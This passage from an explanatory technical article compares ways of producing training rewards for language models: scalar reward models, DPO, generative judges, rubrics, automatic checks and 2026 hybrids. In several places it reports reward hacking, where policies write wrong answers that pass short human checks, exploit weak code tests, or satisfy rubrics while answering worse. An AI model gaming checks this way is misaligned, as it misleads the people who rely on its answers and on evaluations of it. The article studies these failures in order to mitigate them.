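Clipping also limits each score, but it failed, probably because its limits rise with the running average. In a second epoch, win rates also declined for the averaged model and min-max rescaling, but held steady for the logistic version.

These runs used a weak KL penalty of 0.005, and the raw-score policy collapsed completely, to a win rate of 0.1%. Stopping that run at its best checkpoint would have made the loss much smaller. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does little to improve the best checkpoint's win rate and mainly lengthens the period in which stopping is safe. In their runs the reward curve also levelled off within that period, which gives developers a signal to stop that doesn't require an outside judge.

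The benefit was smaller under GRPO, which has no value function to destabilise. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% under the raw score and to about 62% under the logistic version. Qwen3-4B didn't collapse under either reward, and with GRPO the raw score finished slightly ahead, at 84% against 81%. The ceiling can't help best-of-n, because it leaves the order of the answers to a prompt unchanged. Grouping similar scores, as Viswanathan and colleagues do, changes which answers count as different.

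### Labelling what the policy now writes

Fresh comparisons address the cause of the problem, while the other remedies only limit its effects. A labeler who sees forty career ideas next to six good ones will pick the six, and a reward model trained on that choice stops giving ever higher scores to longer lists.

Gao and colleagues use their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model. If a developer covers a distance *d* in *k* equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each, the gold gain increases by β*d* log *k*. In the invented case above, a single run to *d* = 8 gains 0.81, while four rounds of *d* = 2 gain 0.87 each, or 3.47 in total. This estimate is surely too optimistic, because it assumes that every round has as much left to gain as the first, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. Retraining does seem to help, however, since fresh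 comparisons clearly beat old ones in the Google DeepMind experiments described earlier.

New labels don't help where the labelers are mistaken. If a policy has learned to write wrong answers that pass a three-minute check, labelers who again have three minutes will mark many of those answers as chosen. On those prompts, labelers need the extra time and checking tools discussed earlier.

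## Choosing between a scalar reward model and the alternatives

A scalar reward model is one way to turn judgements into a training signal. A developer can also train the policy directly on the labelled pairs, have a language model write a judgement, grade answers against criteria, or check them with a program.

### Training on the pairs directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the earlier formula for the ideal policy, π ∝ π_SFT · exp(*r*/β), to get *r* = β log(π/π_SFT), plus a constant shared by all answers to the same prompt. The constant cancels in the pairwise loss, which becomes

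loss = −log σ(β[log(π(*y*_c)/π_SFT(*y*_c)) − log(π(*y*_r)/π_SFT(*y*_r))]),

where *y*_c is the chosen answer and *y*_r the rejected one. The policy's own probabilities now play the part of the scores. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of career answer A by 5 nats and lowered that of B by 3. With β = 0.1, the implied score gap is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, or a 69% chance that a labeler prefers A.

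DPO doesn't sample or score new answers during training. It needs only the policy and a frozen copy of the SFT model, while PPO needs four networks. It suits a developer who has a fixed set of pairs and one policy to improve. But the policy learns only from the answers in the dataset, which become less like its own as it changes. DPO also doesn't resolve disagreements among labelers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO replaces the explicit reward with an implicit one and still has no theory of whose preferences count.

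### Judges that write before they score

A generative reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and one or more answers, usually two, then writes a critique and a verdict. While writing the critique, it can redo a calculation or check whether an answer follows an instruction, whereas a scalar model must do this in a single forward pass. Generative reward models therefore suit hard questions whose answers no program can check.

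Writing the critique is slow. Wu and colleagues timed an 8-billion-parameter model at 27 seconds per comparison with written reasoning and 0.12 seconds without. An InstructGPT run would need 256,000 comparisons, one for each completion. Done one at a time, they would take 80 days with written reasoning and about 8 hours without it. Running many at once would shorten both times and probably narrow the gap.

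Lambert writes that generative reward models tend to trail other reward models on benchmarks, but this depends on the benchmark. In the results that Wu and colleagues collected, the best scalar model beats the best generative model on RewardBench, 95.1 to 93.9, and the two kinds are about level on JudgeBench. On RM-Bench, the best generative model leads, 88.2 to 82.6.

A model judging which of two responses is better can reach the correct verdict with a bad critique, since even a guess is often right. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models' critiques with human ones for the same pairs. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge. These percentages are rough because a language model compared the critiques, and a critique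 can differ from the human one without being wrong. To address the problem, they reward critiques that match human ones as well as correct verdicts, and use a scalar model to predict the critique reward where no human critique exists.

### Rubrics and automatic checks

A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt. For the career prompt, it might require that the answer has exactly five ideas, that the user can do each one, that none involves quitting, and that the answer is under 300 words. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model marks each criterion 0 or 1 and the reward is the average, so an answer that meets three of these four criteria gets 0.75.

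Rubric grading takes more compute as the number of criteria grows. In the standard set-up in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge writes a separate verdict on each criterion, so ten criteria take ten generations per answer. The paper's lower-compute version freezes the judge and trains a linear classifier to give the probability that an answer meets each criterion.

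Rubrics suit prompts with explicit requirements. *CARE-RL* (2026) describes a reward model that uses rubrics for these prompts and an overall judgement for creative writing, where quality is hard to split into separate checks.

A policy can satisfy a rubric and still answer badly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured how appropriate models' answers to health questions were before and after reinforcement learning on ordinary rubrics. The score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 62.5 to 29.5 for an 8-billion-parameter model. Supervised fine-tuning raised the same scores to 66.3 and 75.6. The paper's redesigned rubrics led to scores 4 to 20 points higher than ordinary ones at all four KL penalty settings tested, but with the strongest penalty the smaller model scored only 53.6, about the same as before training.

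Automatic checks require the fewest resources where they apply. A program compares the final answer with a known one, runs tests on code, or checks a format. Comparing two strings takes almost no compute, and testing code takes as long as the code takes to run. These checks suit mathematics, programming and precise instructions, but they don't measure tone or tact.

They also make mistakes, such as rejecting a correct answer in an unexpected form. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes replacing a standard mathematics checker with a model that verifies answers to science and mathematics questions. Results improved by 2.0% on average over 450 training steps. The system in *AgentOmnia* (2026) uses a language model as a judge whenever a rule-based check fails to run. Models can also exploit weak checks, as with the programs that passed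 two simple tests but were still wrong.

### Two reward models trained on the same preferences

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained scalar and generative reward models from the same Llama models on the same HelpSteer3 human preferences. The generative models ranked answers much better than the scalar ones on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The researchers then used each reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with GRPO.

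To get a reward from the generative model, they had it compare each sampled answer with a reference answer and used the probability that it would judge the sampled answer better. These are the trained policies' length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 chat prompts. The SFT model started at 27.4%.

| Reward | 3B reward model | 8B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 30.5% | 33.2% |
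| Generative, probability of the verdict | 31.4% | 35.8% |
| Generative, number of reference answers beaten | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| The same, with eight votes per comparison | 37.5% | 41.3% |

The generative model's advantage shrinks to 0.9 and 2.6 points with verdict probabilities. A simple win rate near 30% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the smaller difference could be due to chance. At 8 billion parameters, the scalar model led on three of the other four benchmarks.

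Wang and colleagues explain this by noting that the generative model is trained to pick a winner, whereas GRPO needs reward gaps that reflect how much better one answer is than another. Once the model has written a critique that favors A, the next token is almost certain to be "A", so a slightly better answer and a far better one can both get a reward of 0.99. The probability also reflects how confident the model is in its verdict, which isn't the same as how good the answer is.

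Their remedy is to have the model compare each answer with eight fixed reference answers and count the wins. Each win adds 0.1 to the reward, so an answer that beats six of them gets 0.6. This accounts for the jump in the third row, but it requires far more computation. Scoring eight answers to a prompt takes 64 written comparisons, or 512 with voting, while a scalar model needs eight forward passes. Comparing the eight answers with one another instead takes at most 28 comparisons and did nearly as well, at 38.7% with the 8-billion-parameter model.

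The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the generative models were also trained on the labelers' written explanations. The main results don't include a run that used a scalar model to determine which responses beat the reference answers, so some of the gain may come from counting wins rather than from the written reasoning.

The same experiment also tested training directly on the pairs. DPO reached 29.8%, and SimPO, a variant that leaves the SFT model out of the loss, reached 31.2%. Both scored lower than reinforcement learning with the 8-billion-parameter scalar model. When the policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, however, DPO (29.6%) and SimPO (30.4%) both beat reinforcement learning with the 3-billion-parameter scalar model (27.8%). A small scalar reward model may therefore not be worth the extra work.

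### Hybrids of 2026

One kind of hybrid uses a scalar head to score answers after the model has read a written evaluation of them. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model reads all the candidate answers and writes an evaluation that ends with a mark for each. A copy of the model with a scalar head then reads the answers and the evaluation, and the head computes each answer's final score from the hidden state just before its written mark.

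The scorer trains on a version of the pairwise loss that covers whole rankings. The writer's reward is the log-probability that the scorer assigns to the correct ranking. If the scorer gives the correct ranking a probability of 85% after reading one evaluation and 60% after reading another, the rewards are −0.16 and −0.51, and training makes evaluations like the first more common. Training is "end to end" in the sense that the writer is rewarded only for text that helps the scorer, not for giving a correct mark itself.

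All the models below started from the same network and used the same training data. PPE Correctness is a set of difficult questions with checkable answers.

| Reward model | Rank correlation on held-out data like the training data | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0.673 | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| Generative | 0.588 | 81.3 | 64.0 |
| Reasoning and scalar head, separate objectives | 0.706 | 81.7 | 71.9 |
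| Reasoning and scalar head, end to end | 0.712 | 82.8 | 72.1 |

The plain scalar model scored higher than the generative one on familiar data but lower on RM-Bench. Combining the two brought most of the improvement. End-to-end training added only 1.1 and 0.2 points on the two benchmarks in a single run, so that gain is uncertain. The plain scalar model was still better on PPE's instruction-following questions, at 64.1 against 55.4. In a short reinforcement learning test, the policy trained with the end-to-end model won 58.5% of length-adjusted comparisons against the one trained with the scalar model. The method doesn't save computation, since each evaluation can run to 8,192 tokens, though one evaluation covers all the candidates.

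To save computation, Wu and colleagues' hybrid model first gives a verdict in one pass, from the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B", and writes out its reasoning only if two measures of confidence are both low. The quick verdict imitates a scalar model but doesn't use a value head. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 84.3 on RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, against 77.6 for quick verdicts alone and 84.2 for reasoning every time. It used 22.5% fewer tokens and took 27.1% less time than reasoning every time.

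The savings are modest because only 39% of the cases ended with the quick verdict. They were smallest on JudgeBench, the hardest test, at 6.2% of tokens, compared with 39.1% on RewardBench. On JudgeBench, reasoning corrected 26% of the verdicts but changed 18% from right to wrong.

The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, an ordinary scalar model, comes close to this hybrid, averaging 83.2 on the same three benchmarks with one pass per answer. Both start from the same model family, but Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on 26 million filtered pairs, compared with 20,000 examples for the hybrid. Far more data can apparently replace much of the reasoning, although the hybrid still scores 5.3 points higher on RM-Bench.

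Wu and colleagues also describe a router by Xu and colleagues (2026) that uses an actual reward model for the quick score and sends uncertain cases to DeepSeek-R1. The router scored 91.6 on RewardBench, slightly below Wu and colleagues' hybrid, and 81.9 on RM-Bench, six points below the hybrid.

### What named models use

Among prominent recent models, the clearest documented use of learned preference rewards is in the last training stage of DeepSeek's R1 (2025), which used them for general requests.

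*GLM-5* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, describes a mixture of rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models for general requests. According to the report, the outcome models give steady signals and train efficiently but are easier for a policy to exploit, while the generative ones are harder to exploit but noisier. The outcome models are learned and probably scalar, but they may not have been trained on preference pairs, because "outcome reward model" often means a network trained on answers marked right or wrong.

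Step 3.5 Flash uses a generative reward model when answers cannot be checked. The model compares each answer with a fixed reference and penalises excessive length. Its training loss is close to the scalar model's pairwise loss, so it keeps the Bradley-Terry approach without a separate scalar reward model. *AgentOmnia* describes converting both rules and rubrics to rewards of 0 or 1.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes merging more than ten specialist models into one by training a single model to match the specialists' token probabilities on its own outputs. This step needs no reward score, but the specialists had already been trained with reinforcement learning, which does need one.

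Outsiders can't tell whether current versions of the leading closed models use a scalar reward model, and a few Chinese technical reports are a weak basis for guessing. Lambert notes that the most complex models have been released without full details of their training, and gives ChatGPT and Claude as examples of leading models. OpenAI mentions a "primary reward signal" in its account of the GPT-4o update but doesn't say what kind of model produced it.

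### Which to choose

Automatic checks have the strongest support in this table. The evidence in the rows that recommend written reasoning comes from small models and few runs, and the advice on creative writing is mostly a judgement about cost.

| Task | Available data | Compute for scoring | Choice the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, code or formats that a program can check | Known answers or tests | Very little | Automatic checks, with a model as verifier for answers in unexpected forms |
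| General chat, with one policy to improve | A fixed set of pairs | None | DPO or SimPO |
| General chat, with best-of-n or repeated training | Pairs that include the policy's own answers | One pass per answer | Scalar reward model |
| Hard questions that no program can check | Tens of thousands of pairs, ideally with written explanations | Plenty | Generative model that counts wins, or a scalar head that reads written reasoning |
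| Hard questions that no program can check | Millions of filtered pairs, or a public model trained on them | One pass per answer | Scalar reward model, tested on the policy's own answers |
| Requests with explicit requirements | Criteria for each prompt | One judgement per criterion | Rubrics, with a separate measure of quality to catch exploitation |
| Creative writing and tone | Pairs labelled by the intended readers | One pass per answer | Scalar reward model |
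| A mixture of these | Some of each | Moderate | A different reward for each type of prompt |
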